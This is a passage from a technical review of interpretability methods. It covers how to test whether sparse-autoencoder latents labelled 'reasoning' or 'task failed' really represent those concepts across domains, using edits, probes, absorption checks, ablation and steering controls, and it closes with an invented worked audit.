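Karne acknowledges that the factor of four is an upper bound, because the selection required the latents to fire on English. The comparison between scripts does not have this problem. The SAEs had only 10 to 20 active latents per token, so absorption may explain some of the misses. A latent for Serbian text about a topic could have fired instead of the general one. The design is still a good model for tests of success latents, with Python, arithmetic and shopping in place of the languages.

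Labels can also score high when the language model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In the largest model, the labels scored similarly on fuzzing whether the weights were trained or random. Scores were close to chance in a control that replaced each token's input vector with new noise every time the token occurred. A random network still gives the same word a similar activation vector each time, which is enough for an SAE to learn latents for particular words and for another language model to label them correctly.

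Heap and colleagues suggest looking at how many different tokens activate a latent. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "Error" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Average entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Entropy takes little compute to measure and can be used to find word detectors, but a high value is only a rough sign of abstraction, because a latent for the layout of a terminal session could also fire on many different tokens.

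Better scoring can expose some of these faults. *FADE* (2025) combines four measures and warns that relying on one alone can mislead. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that one of the four, clarity, tests whether texts written from the label activate the latent more than random texts do. For a latent labelled "errors", a researcher could request such texts separately for each domain.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two language models that write labels and test each other's. It also includes as many as 50 harder negatives, which are passages where the candidate does not fire but a latent with a similar decoder direction does. These help expose labels that are too broad. However, they are also where absorption would occur, so a low score on them does not show which concept the candidate's direction represents.

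### Why a sparse dictionary can prefer a cue

Ma and colleagues combined edits to text with a search for counterexamples in their study of latents for reasoning. Their starting point was the simplified model described earlier, with its fixed cue and varying behaviour:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the cue's direction, and $g$ is random variation with an average of zero, spread evenly over $m$ other directions. The SAE is allowed a perfect dictionary with one latent per direction, and all these directions are at right angles. The theorem states that with an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the expected squared activity left in the other $m$ latents is at most

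$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

Before the penalty, this activity was $b^2$. The bound falls exponentially as $m$ increases. The table uses $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and the exact expression from the proof.

| Directions over which the behaviour varies | Cue that remains | Behaviour that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56 percent | 42 percent |
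| 25 | 56 percent | 8.5 percent |
| 100 | 56 percent | 0.2 percent |

Both columns show squared strength. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of active latents, but that result matters only when the behaviour varies over far more directions than there are active latents.

The theorem explains why an SAE might keep a cue when a behaviour has no direction of its own, but it does not show that reasoning or success lacks such a direction. It assumes that the random part $g$ averages zero, so only the cue is common to all the examples. If every failure shared a direction, that direction would be as stable as the cue, and the penalty would treat both the same way.

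### Adding a latent's favourite words to ordinary text

The experiments cover 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. The main 14 cover two Gemma 3 models at three layers each and a distilled DeepSeek model at one layer, each on two collections of written reasoning. Six more use older Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. The last two rank candidates by AUROC and by firing frequency instead of Cohen's $d$. In each configuration, Ma and colleagues kept the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, though the results for one configuration include only 78.

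For each latent, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning text. They then inserted a few into ordinary 64-token passages, using eight methods such as putting three words at the start or scattering them through the passage. They compared the latent's peak activity in 500 altered and 500 unaltered passages, and classified the latent by the largest effect any method produced. The shares below are for the 1,400 candidates in the main set.

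| Class | Cohen's $d$ | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | at least 0.8 | 44 percent |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12 percent |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18 percent |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 26 percent |

Between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates in each main configuration responded at least weakly. In the other eight, the range was 43 to 96 percent.

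Choosing the best of eight methods could inflate these figures, but probably not by much. With 500 passages in each group, an effect of 0.2 is more than three standard errors, so a latent that did not respond to the inserted words would rarely reach it even in eight attempts. The weak class still deserves less weight than the strong one. If activity were normally distributed, an altered passage would score higher than an unaltered one only 56 percent of the time at an effect of 0.2, compared with 71 percent at 0.8.

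The test lacks a control that inserts unrelated words in the same places. Three stray words at the start of a passage disrupt it, and some latents may respond to the disruption. At layer 22 of the larger Gemma 3 model, the words added in the paper's test raised average activity on ordinary text from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text. However, the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text, so the added words did not fully reproduce the usual response.

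One of the two reasoning collections contains difficult mathematics problems, and the other contains questions from many subjects. For the six Gemma 3 model and layer pairs, the collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents, so a latent chosen on mathematics often isn't among the best on general questions. The overlap would also be low if each collection brought out different parts of a split concept, so it doesn't show that reasoning has no shared representation.

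### Asking a model for counterexamples

Up to 20 latents from each configuration that did not respond to added words went through a second test. Gemini 3 Pro used the examples that activated each latent most strongly to propose what the latent might detect, then wrote two kinds of text. Some texts had the proposed pattern, and Gemini classified them as containing no reasoning. The others restated the original reasoning in different words.

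A false positive had to activate the latent at more than half its highest value on the original reasoning examples. A false negative had to stay below 5 percent of that value. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three valid examples of each. After these rounds, it judged none of the 248 latents from the main configurations to be genuine reasoning latents, and was highly confident that 236 of them detected something else. Another 126 latents from the other configurations had the same result.

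Latent 13118 in the smaller Gemma 3 model fired on a passage about multiplying by 400 in two steps. Gemini labeled it a detector of words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step descriptions, then activated it with instructions for packing china and ironing shirts. Another latent, 1123, responded to the combination of "I", "first" and adverbs such as "effectively", even in a passage about stocking a break room with coffee.

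These examples are good evidence against the label "mathematical reasoning", but weaker evidence against a broader label such as "planning", since someone who decides to wrap the plates separately is also planning. A test on errors can avoid much of this ambiguity by checking the outcome, because whether a program returns the right number does not depend on the words around it.

The zero out of 248 also does not mean zero recall. If a latent missed 10 percent of valid paraphrases at random, fifty attempts would produce at least three misses 89 percent of the time, so even this fairly reliable latent would usually fail the false-negative half of the test. The speed of the search is better evidence of how reliable the latents were. The paper gives timings for 153 latents, and about three quarters were finished within two rounds, which contain ten paraphrases in total. A latent that missed only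 10 percent would produce at least three misses in ten paraphrases just 7 percent of the time. Most of the tested latents were therefore probably much less reliable than that on these texts, although Gemini was deliberately looking for texts they would fail on.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by contrast. They allow that a latent might respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning, and that information about reasoning might be spread across many latents or represented nonlinearly. They recommend treating a latent's correlation with a behaviour as a hypothesis. This caution is sensible, because their results show that selecting latents this way often finds cues, but do not show that the models lack a representation of reasoning.

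### Changing the words without changing the outcome

The same tests work for success and failure latents if each edit leaves the outcome unchanged. Adding an error message to a successful transcript can turn it into a failed one, so the researcher should run the program again or check the final state of the task. There are three useful edits, which build on the earlier control for error vocabulary:

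- Add error words to successes. A variable can become `error_rate`, a comment can mention exceptions, and a log can report "0 errors". The words should include those that activate the candidate most. A matched set of transcripts should get unrelated words in the same places.
- Remove error words from failures. Enough information must remain for the model to tell that the run failed.
- Move the same failure to another domain. A Python loop leaves out the last item in a list, a written sum leaves out its last number, and a shopping agent leaves out the last item the user requested. Each failure needs a successful version with the same format and length.

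Suppose a candidate with the label "errors" gives these invented results on 100 texts of each kind:

| Texts | Number on which the latent fires |
|---|---|
| Successful Python runs | 3 |
| The same runs with error words | 58 |
| The same runs with unrelated words | 5 |
| Failed Python runs | 94 |
| The same runs without error words | 41 |
| The same failures as written sums | 12 |

Error words alone activate the latent in more than half the successful runs, so "the run failed" is a poor description of it. But the latent also responds to more than those words, since it fires on 41 failures without them and on only 3 ordinary successes. A mixed label such as "error messages and some wrong results in Python" would fit better. The 12 firings on written sums suggest that the latent is specific to code, but this needs another check.

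### When silence counts against a general label

A latent firing where its label is false is stronger evidence against the label than the latent failing to fire where the label is true. This is an inference from how absorption works, not a finding of Ma and colleagues. Absorption stops a general latent from firing on some true cases, but it doesn't cause the latent to fire on false ones. If a latent labeled "the run failed" fires on a successful run because the log contains "0 errors", absorption can't explain the mismatch. If the latent doesn't fire on a failure described in new words, absorption could be the reason.

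A latent may fire on a cue for more than one reason. The model may represent the idea of an error whenever someone mentions one, much as Claude 3 Sonnet's latents for dangerous AI became active in innocent conversations. To check this, a researcher can apply a dense probe for failure to the edited successes. If the probe's score also rises, the cue has changed the model's representation and the latent may accurately reflect that change, but it would still be a poor detector of failed runs.

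Before counting a case where the feature does not fire as evidence against a general label, the researcher should repeat the earlier absorption check, using a dense probe trained without data from the new domain. The table adds a test of whether the candidate's decoder direction has a clear component along the probe's direction.

| Probe detects the failure | Candidate shares the probe's direction | Another latent supplies it | Likely explanation |
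|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Absorption |
| Yes | Yes | No | The SAE fails to reconstruct the direction there |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | The candidate is narrow, though the model may have a shared direction |
| No | Yes or no | Cannot tell | The edit hid the failure, or the domains share no direction that the probe can find |

In the invented example, the candidate does not activate on 88 written sums. Suppose its decoder direction is close to that of a probe trained on Python and shopping failures, and the probe detects 70 of the 88 failures. In 60 of those 70, a latent for wrong totals supplies the probe's direction, so these cases are probably absorption and should not count against a general label. In the other 10, the SAE has failed to reconstruct a direction that the model represents, which makes the candidate a less reliable detector but doesn't make its direction narrow.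 The 18 failures that the probe misses are inconclusive. If the candidate's decoder direction were instead unrelated to the probe's, all 70 detected failures would be evidence that the candidate is specific to code.

Ma and colleagues did not apply this check to the false negatives they found. Their 5 percent threshold excludes many cases of partial absorption, where the general latent still fires weakly, but it does not exclude full absorption. Most of their paraphrases also removed several features of the text at once, including the first person and the usual order of steps. Their false positives are therefore stronger evidence than their false negatives, although it is unclear whether planning a household task counts as reasoning.

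After these tests, the researcher can often keep the latent and narrow its label. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, treats labels as brief aids to the reader, not definitive names. A useful label for a success latent would also state where it has worked, for example "failed Python runs, often triggered by error words, untested on web tasks". If the researcher rewrites the label after seeing the counterexamples, the new label needs to be tested on new texts, because it was written to fit the old ones.

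## Testing whether interventions carry over between domains

A latent may fire on failures in both Python and arithmetic even if the model uses its direction in only one of these domains, or in neither. If the domains share a representation of failure, changing it should change how the model responds to failures in both. For example, an intervention that stops an agent from fixing broken programs should also stop it from rechecking wrong sums.

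### Ablation and steering

To ablate a latent is to set it to zero while the model runs. The researcher subtracts the latent's contribution from the activation vector and leaves everything else in place, including the SAE's reconstruction error:

$$x \leftarrow x - f_i(x)\,W^{dec}_i$$

To steer with a latent is to add its decoder direction at a chosen strength $b$:

$$x \leftarrow x + b\,W^{dec}_i$$

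Ablating a latent has no effect on tokens where it is inactive, but steering can add its decoder direction at any token. If absorption has stopped a general error latent from firing on Python exceptions, ablating it won't affect how the model handles them, but steering with it might still make the model treat a working program as broken. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns of this mismatch between encoder and decoder. If steering transfers between domains and ablation doesn't, researchers should therefore look for an absorbing latent.

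Steering shows how the model can use a direction, which may differ from how the model normally uses it. Ablation is better evidence of normal use, so the design below relies mainly on ablation.

### A design for two domains

The measured outcome should mean the same thing in both domains, even if the behaviour looks different. After a failed step, a coding agent might edit the program instead of submitting it, and a model doing arithmetic might recalculate instead of moving on. In both cases, the researcher can measure how often the model revises or rechecks its work after failed steps and after successful ones.

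Comparing which words the latent promotes in each domain would be a poor substitute. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated latents of Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all next tokens changed. They studied 239 latents selected on tasks such as copying a word or following a rule given in the prompt. For 159 latents, the changes fitted none of the patterns they tested for, and for another 74 they were diffuse. Only three latents had a consistent direction of effect. A latent that helps with copying has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the output varies even if its function stays the same. A failure latent could likewise promote a line number in Python and a new calculation in arithmetic.

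With Python as the first domain and arithmetic as the second, the test goes as follows:

1. Select failure latents using only Python data.
2. Ablate them on new Python cases and check that the outcome changes.
3. Ablate the same latents in arithmetic, without adjusting anything.
4. Repeat step 3 with the control interventions described below.
5. Swap the domains and start again.

Step 2 matters because a latent that predicts failure well may have little effect even in its own domain. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 2 9B, which gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Ablating the latent that their activity-based search ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They recommend choosing latents by the estimated effect of the intervention itself:

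$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x) \cdot \nabla F(x)\right]$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the change that the intervention makes to the activations, and $\nabla F(x)$ is the gradient of the outcome, such as the log-probability of an answer. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt. This estimate predicted the right direction for 91 to 97 percent of the single-latent ablations that had any effect. Retrying isn't a smooth quantity, so a researcher would need to use a smooth stand-in as $F$, such as the log-probability of the word that begins a retry.

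The invented results below show the controls for step 4.

| Intervention in arithmetic | Model recalculates after a wrong sum | Model recalculates after a correct sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 percent | 5 percent |
| Ablate the latents selected in Python | 42 percent | 5 percent |
| Ablate the latents selected in arithmetic | 24 percent | 4 percent |
| Ablate random latents that fire equally often | 58 percent | 5 percent |
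| Subtract a random direction of equal size | 57 percent | 6 percent |

The random latents and the random direction show how much of the fall any disturbance would cause. The latents selected in arithmetic show how large an effect the method can produce in that domain. A simple measure of transfer compares the two falls after subtracting the fall from random latents:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{(60 - 42) - (60 - 58)}{(60 - 24) - (60 - 58)} = \frac{16}{34} \approx 0.47$$

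The Python latents have about half the effect of arithmetic's own latents, which suggests that the domains share part of the mechanism. If arithmetic's own latents had no effect, the experiment could not have detected transfer.

The random latents should match the candidates' firing rate and strength in the domain of the intervention, since a latent can fire often in Python and rarely in arithmetic. One random set is not enough. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a physics model, reports that a few unusually active control sets made the average control effect much larger than the median. Reporting each control set's effect avoids this problem. Hoang and colleagues used 20 matched sets for each comparison. In one case, ablating nine selected latents reduced accuracy on a word-classification task from 100 to 18.4 percent, while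 ablating the random sets left it at 93.6 percent on average.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a lack of transfer, using individual neurons instead of SAE latents. For each pair of tasks, the researchers ablated the 0.1 percent of neurons that mattered most for one task and measured accuracy on the other. Ablating neurons selected on a language task reduced performance by 20.4 percent on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5 percent in other domains. The small effect in other domains is informative because the same kind of ablation had a large effect within language.

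### When the concept is split or absorbed

Ablating a single latent can have no effect in another domain even when the domains share a direction. Exceptions, arithmetic slips and failed tool calls in the earlier splitting example each add the shared direction $g$ and half of a direction of their own, and each has a separate latent. Ablating the exception latent therefore does nothing in arithmetic, although $g$ is present there.

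The same problem can occur within one domain. Suppose two latents each supply half of the error signal, and the agent retries whenever the signal is above 40 percent of its usual strength. Ablating either latent alone leaves 50 percent, so the agent still retries. The retries stop only when both are ablated, which shows that the agent relies on them. Guo and colleagues give the opposite case, in which two quantities always rise and fall together but the model uses only one. Changing the other has no effect, even though it predicts the outcome perfectly.

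The researcher should therefore also ablate the whole set of related latents, including any that may have absorbed the general direction. This can show that the set matters, but not that its members share anything. In arithmetic, only the arithmetic latent in the set fires, so ablating the set is the same as ablating that latent.

To test for sharing, the researcher can remove just the direction that the latents have in common. The steps are to average the decoder directions from the other domains, scale the result to length one, call it $u$, and subtract the part of each latent's contribution that lies along $u$:

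$$x \leftarrow x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,(W^{dec}_i \cdot u)\,u$$

$S$ is the whole set, including the arithmetic latent, but the data used to find $u$ must exclude arithmetic. The table shows what each intervention removes from an arithmetic slip.

| Intervention | If the domains share $g$ | If they share nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the exception latent | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ablate all three latents | The whole error signal | The whole error signal |
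| Remove the common direction of the exception and tool-call latents | 89 percent of $g$, and nothing specific to arithmetic | Nothing |

Only the last intervention distinguishes the two cases. If it stops the model from recalculating wrong sums, the model's arithmetic uses a direction that the researcher found without arithmetic data. A null result is weaker evidence, because the average is a poor estimate of $g$ when the specific parts are large. If each kind of error added three times its own direction instead of half of it, the same intervention would remove only 18 percent of $g$. Averaging over more domains would improve the estimate.

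The formula also misses anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. Removing $u$ from the full activation vector would include that part, but would also disturb any unrelated concept whose direction overlaps with $u$. In either version, the common direction of latents for successful steps again serves as a control.

### Latents for returning to the topic

The best-controlled ablation of latents related to a model's own mistakes concerns one kind of mistake, drifting off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering it with a latent unrelated to the question. The steered model usually drifted towards the latent's topic. In 7.4 percent of responses it then explicitly started again, with words like "Wait, I made a mistake!", and in 3.8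 percent the last attempt was also better than the first. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses from the models they tested contained a restart.

To find latents involved in this, the researchers collected one normal response to each of their 38 questions, then shuffled the responses so that each question had the wrong answer. They searched for latents whose activity differed between the matched and shuffled pairs and found 26. When they ablated all 26 during steering, the share of responses with repeated attempts fell by about a quarter, from 7.4 to 5.5 percent. With nearly 4,900 responses in each condition, that drop is almost four standard errors. The average score of the first attempt hardly changed (26.3 to 27.4 out of 100), so the ablation didn't simply make the model worse at answering.

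As a control, they ablated three sets of 26 random latents that fired about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. Repeated attempts rose slightly, to 7.9 percent. This is good evidence that the selected set is special, though the random sets could be matched more closely. The researchers measured the latents' activity on unsteered responses, but the selected latents fire 4.4 times as strongly in the off-topic parts of self-corrected responses as in ordinary responses. Ablating them may therefore have removed much more from the activations than ablating the random latents did.

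A second control used 20 new questions on biology, history, economics, physics and literature. McKenzie and colleagues write that ablation reduced successful self-correction by 30 to 45 percent on these questions, but their own table gives a smaller reduction for the full set:

| Ablation on new questions | Repeated attempts | Successful self-corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 percent | 5.0 percent |
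| The 18 latents that fire more on off-topic text | 5.4 percent | 3.3 percent |
| The 8 latents that fire less on off-topic text | 4.6 percent | 2.9 percent |
| All 26 | 5.9 percent | 3.8 percent |

The rate of successful self-correction fell from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, a relative drop of 24 percent. Each condition had about 239 responses, so this is a drop from 12 successful self-corrections to 9. The fall in repeated attempts, from 23 responses to 14, is about 1.5 standard errors. These results agree with the main experiment but would be weak evidence by themselves.

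The study supports a causal claim about the set of latents but does not establish what each latent does. The researchers expected only the latents that fire more on off-topic text to matter, but ablating the other eight had a similar effect. They do not go as far as calling the set a detector. The measure also counts only explicit restarts, so some of the latents might help the model write phrases like "wait" without helping it detect that it has gone off topic. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the start of an off-topic response to continue, it corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, which shows that off-topic text can trigger restarts without steering.

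The new questions test transfer between topics but not between domains, because every prompt asks for an explanation, the drift always comes from steering, and success always means a better explanation. Nobody yet knows whether the same latents affect how a model responds to a failed unit test or a wrong sum. An informative next experiment would be to ablate these latents while a coding agent reads a failed test, using the same controls.

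### Transfer between reasoning tasks

Other researchers have selected latents on one task and intervened on another, though for reasoning and not for success. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for latents that make a model work through a problem before answering. They compared activity under prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that ask for a direct answer, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then steered with the best latent at the first generated token, at the same strength on every task. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

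| Task | Direct answer | Direct answer with steering | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 24.5 percent | 73.3 percent | 79.3 percent |
| Logical deduction (BBH) | 50.8 percent | 61.6 percent | 77.2 percent |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.7 percent | 28.2 percent | 20.7 percent |

The latent transfers to logic puzzles but apparently not to science. He and colleagues also selected latents separately on each task, which provides a control for this result. The latent selected on GPQA did not improve performance on GPQA either, though it helped with mathematics and logic. Step-by-step prompting didn't help on GPQA, so there was no benefit for a latent to carry over, and the null result is little evidence either way on whether science questions share the representation.

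They also suppressed 25 latents in a small Qwen model during step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy fell from 61.1 to 12.1 percent in mathematics and from 98.8 to 62.8 percent in logic, but rose from 18.8 to 21.7 percent in science. The drops are large, but the researchers tuned the suppression strength separately for each task and compared the results only with unsuppressed runs. Suppressing 25 random latents at the same strengths would show how much of the drop is specific to the chosen latents.

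The top 25 candidates from different tasks had only 4 to 11 latents in common. This low overlap suggests largely separate mechanisms, yet steering with latents from one task worked on another. High overlap can also mislead if it is taken as proof of a shared mechanism. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "value neurons", which track how likely the model is to succeed, overlap across three datasets far more than chance. These neurons are more relevant to success than reasoning latents are, but an intervention is still needed to test whether they do the same thing in each dataset.

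In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between mathematics and code. They used gradients to find components of the activation vector that affect whether a small Qwen model solves mathematics problems, then amplified those components on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The share of correct programs rose from 11.6 to 21.3 percent (from 19 programs to 35), while the best of three other selection methods reached 15.2 percent. This is some of the best evidence for an effect that crosses domains, although the study did not compare against randomly chosen components, and the components are not SAE latents. Transfer from code to common-sense questions was much weaker. Accuracy rose from 21.1 to 22.7 percent on five-option questions, where guessing gives 20 percent.

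A component could improve accuracy in both mathematics and code by making the model write longer or more careful answers, without representing whether either answer is right, so better accuracy in both domains doesn't imply a shared representation of success. He et al. note that stronger activity of their latent did not predict correct answers, and they describe the latent as a signal for a mode of reasoning.

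### How steering can mislead

Adding a large enough vector in any direction to a model's activations will damage its output. In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with three latents selected on written reasoning. None improved accuracy on competition mathematics or GPQA, and one lowered the GPQA score from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. Guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The drop alone doesn't show that the latent matters for reasoning, because a random vector of the same size might have caused it too.

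The effect of steering can also rise and then fall with strength. McKenzie and colleagues found that self-correction was most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering caused little drift and strong steering produced repetitive nonsense. If the model breaks down at a lower strength in arithmetic than in Python, testing a single strength could show an effect in one domain and none in the other. It is therefore better to test several strengths, all below the point where performance on an unrelated task declines.

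A latent's range on ordinary text is a sensible limit for steering strength. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the direction of nearly every steering effect when the strength matched a latent's highest observed activity. At five times that strength, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size. The largest change to the code error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was also five times its highest observed activity. Effects at this strength may reveal more about how the model responds to extreme inputs than about the latent.

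Vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) compares interventions that shift the distribution of output tokens by the same amount. Matching this shift is a useful second control alongside equal length, because it tests whether the candidate changes the chosen outcome more than another intervention that disturbs the output as much.

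A cue latent can pass all these controls. For example, steering with a latent for the word "error" may make the model report failures in Python, arithmetic and shopping without changing its judgement of whether anything failed. This problem is easy to notice when the latent promotes something irrelevant, like the digit 8 in the Gemma code study, but harder when it promotes the words the researcher is counting.

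One remedy is to ask for the verdict as a letter, with A meaning "failed" in half the prompts and B in the other half. A latent that promotes particular words should not consistently favour the letter that means failure. Another remedy is to measure actions, such as whether the agent submits its work or runs it again. Suppose that after a candidate latent is ablated, the agent reports failure in 40 percent of failed runs, down from 80, but still reruns 78 percent of them, down from 80. The latent then mainly affects how the agent talks about failure. If both figures fall by half, in several domains and with different verdict formats, a shared representation of failure is the more likely explanation.

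## A worked audit of one candidate feature

This audit and its numbers are invented, but its steps are the tests from the earlier sections. A researcher finds a latent with the automated label "task failed" in an SAE with 65,536 latents, and tests whether it represents failure in any kind of task. A task counts as failed if its final state is wrong, whatever the agent reports.

The researcher collects 1,000 failures and 1,000 successes in each of four domains. Every failure has a matching success from another attempt by the same model at the same task. Without this matching, a latent could score well by detecting hard tasks. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate had an AUROC of 0.945 on a large set of coding runs, but exactly 0.5 when ranking runs of the same task.

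| Domain | Failures on which the latent fires | Successes on which it fires | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python debugging | 820 | 30 | 0.82 |
| Arithmetic | 310 | 15 | 0.31 |
| Web forms | 120 | 8 | 0.12 |
| File management | 90 | 7 | 0.09 |

The recall figures all have standard errors of 1.5 percentage points or less, so the gaps between Python and the other domains are real. On these figures alone, the latent looks like a Python feature whose label is too broad.

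### Where the web-form failures went

The researcher next trains a dense probe only on Python runs and applies it to web forms. The probe catches 800 of the 1,000 failures and wrongly flags 90 successes. It therefore learned something from Python failures that also separates failed web forms from successful ones.

The candidate misses 690 of the 800 failures that the probe catches. Before calling these absorption, the researcher checks that the latent and the probe cover the same tokens. Guo and colleagues found that in 213 of 548 cases where zeroing a latent should have had a clear effect, the latent never fired at the final position, the only one their probe read. Here the researcher counts the candidate as firing if it is active anywhere in the web page's response, and it still misses 690 failures.

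For each miss, the researcher computes how much every active latent contributes along the probe direction. As the case of "short" showed, this calculation must account for how strongly each latent fires. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly distinguishes ranking latents by alignment alone from weighting alignment by activity. On 520 of the 690 misses, one latent that fires almost only on failed web forms accounts for most of the contribution along the probe direction.

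Ablation confirms this. On those 520 runs, zeroing the web latent lowers the probability that the agent rechecks the form far more than zeroing any other latent does. Once the researcher removes the probe direction from the web latent, zeroing what is left has little effect. All 1,000 web failures now have a place:

| Probe catches the failure | Candidate fires | Web latent supplies the direction | Failures | Likely explanation |
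|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not needed | 110 | The candidate works |
| Yes | No | Yes | 520 | Absorption |
| Yes | No | No | 170 | The SAE fails to reconstruct the direction |
| No | Yes | Not needed | 10 | The probe misses a failure that the candidate detects |
| No | No | Cannot tell | 190 | Inconclusive |

The absorption rate, as Chanin and colleagues define it, is 520/800, or 65 percent. If the researcher had run the ablations on a random sample of 200 misses, the estimate would usually have been within about four points of that figure.

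The candidate and the web latent together fire on 640 of the 1,000 web failures, a recall of 64 percent. The web latent also fires on 30 successes that the candidate does not fire on, bringing the pair's false alarms to 38 and its precision to 94 percent. Precision matters here because a latent for web forms in general would also have raised recall, but it would have fired on the successes too.

### The verdict

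The first reading was wrong. Python and web forms share a direction for failure, which this dictionary stores in two latents. "Task failed" describes that direction reasonably well, but it poorly describes when the candidate fires.

The other tests support the same conclusion. When the researcher removes error words from the failed web runs without changing their outcome, the two latents still fire on 578 of the 640. Latents close to the candidate's direction also appear at the other widths, L0 values and seeds, and the gaps on web forms are larger in wider dictionaries. The agent normally rechecks a failed form in 64 percent of runs. It does so in 36 percent when the researcher removes a Python-derived direction from the web latent's contribution, and in 62 percent when they remove a random direction of the same size.

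Comparing when the two latents fire would not have revealed the connection, since they never fire on the same run. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that, if the rest of the model is treated as linear, the similarity of two latents' effects across inputs cannot exceed their co-activation. That similarity would be zero for these two latents, although both supply the failure direction.

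The verdict doesn't yet extend to arithmetic (recall 0.31) or file management (recall 0.09), which each need their own breakdown. The recall in these domains could reflect absorption, or the model may represent those failures separately.

### Changing one result at a time

#### The Python-trained probe is at chance on web forms

Suppose the probe still catches 800 failures but also flags 800 successes. It then carries no information about web failures, and there is no evidence that the web latent has absorbed anything. The candidate again counts as a Python feature, but only provisionally, because chance-level transfer is weak evidence that a concept is domain-specific.

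In an extreme example from Cho and colleagues, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of true and hallucinated answers. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, so the information was present in the activations, but the absolute cosine between the two directions was only 0.08. The researcher should therefore train one probe on web forms and another on the other three domains together. If only the web-form probe works, separate concepts are the best explanation, although a weak shared direction remains possible. If neither works, the researcher may be reading the wrong layer or token.

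The result may also differ between models, so an audit of one model is weak evidence about another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), correctness probes for a Llama model, when applied to other question datasets, kept 81 percent of their advantage over guessing the more common label. Probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse on average than that guess.

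#### Removing error words silences both latents

Now suppose that, without error words, the two latents fire on 20 of the 640 failures instead of 578. The count of 520 is still correct, since the web latent did supply the probe direction in those runs. But the direction now seems to represent error wording, and the absorption test would give the same result for a cue as for a concept. The ablation results also fit this reading, since an agent may recheck a form just because the page contains the word "error".

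Two checks are needed before accepting it. A third latent may have taken over on the edited runs, and repeating the calculation of contributions would show this. The edit may also have removed the model's only evidence of the failure. If the agent still rechecks the edited forms about as often as before, it evidently still detects the failure, and "error messages" is the better label for both latents.

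*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) offers a way to test the opposite edit. It keeps an agent's failing action and replaces the response with a report of success, written from the details of that action so that it doesn't look out of place. If the candidate stops activating on such runs, it responds to what the feedback reports, since the action is as wrong as before. The paper also uses a neutral acknowledgement, which helps to separate the effect of removing bad news from that of adding good news.

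#### The latent is general only in the smallest dictionary

In this version, a dictionary with 4,096 latents has one latent that fires on most failures in both domains, while every wider dictionary has a separate latent for each domain. Splitting and merging would both produce this pattern. The Python-trained probe favours splitting, because it also works on web forms, and a merged latent can't explain that when the probe was trained without a dictionary. As a further check, the cosine between the two single-domain latents should be well above zero if they share a direction.

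The researcher can therefore still conclude that Python and web forms share a direction, but no longer that a general latent recurs across dictionaries. If the probe's accuracy were also at chance, merging would be the better explanation.

#### Ablation works in Python alone

Suppose removing the Python-derived direction makes the agent less likely to recheck its Python programs but leaves its behaviour on web forms unchanged. Absorption would still appear in a score based on projection, because the web latent still supplies the probe direction on 520 runs, but not in a score based on ablation.

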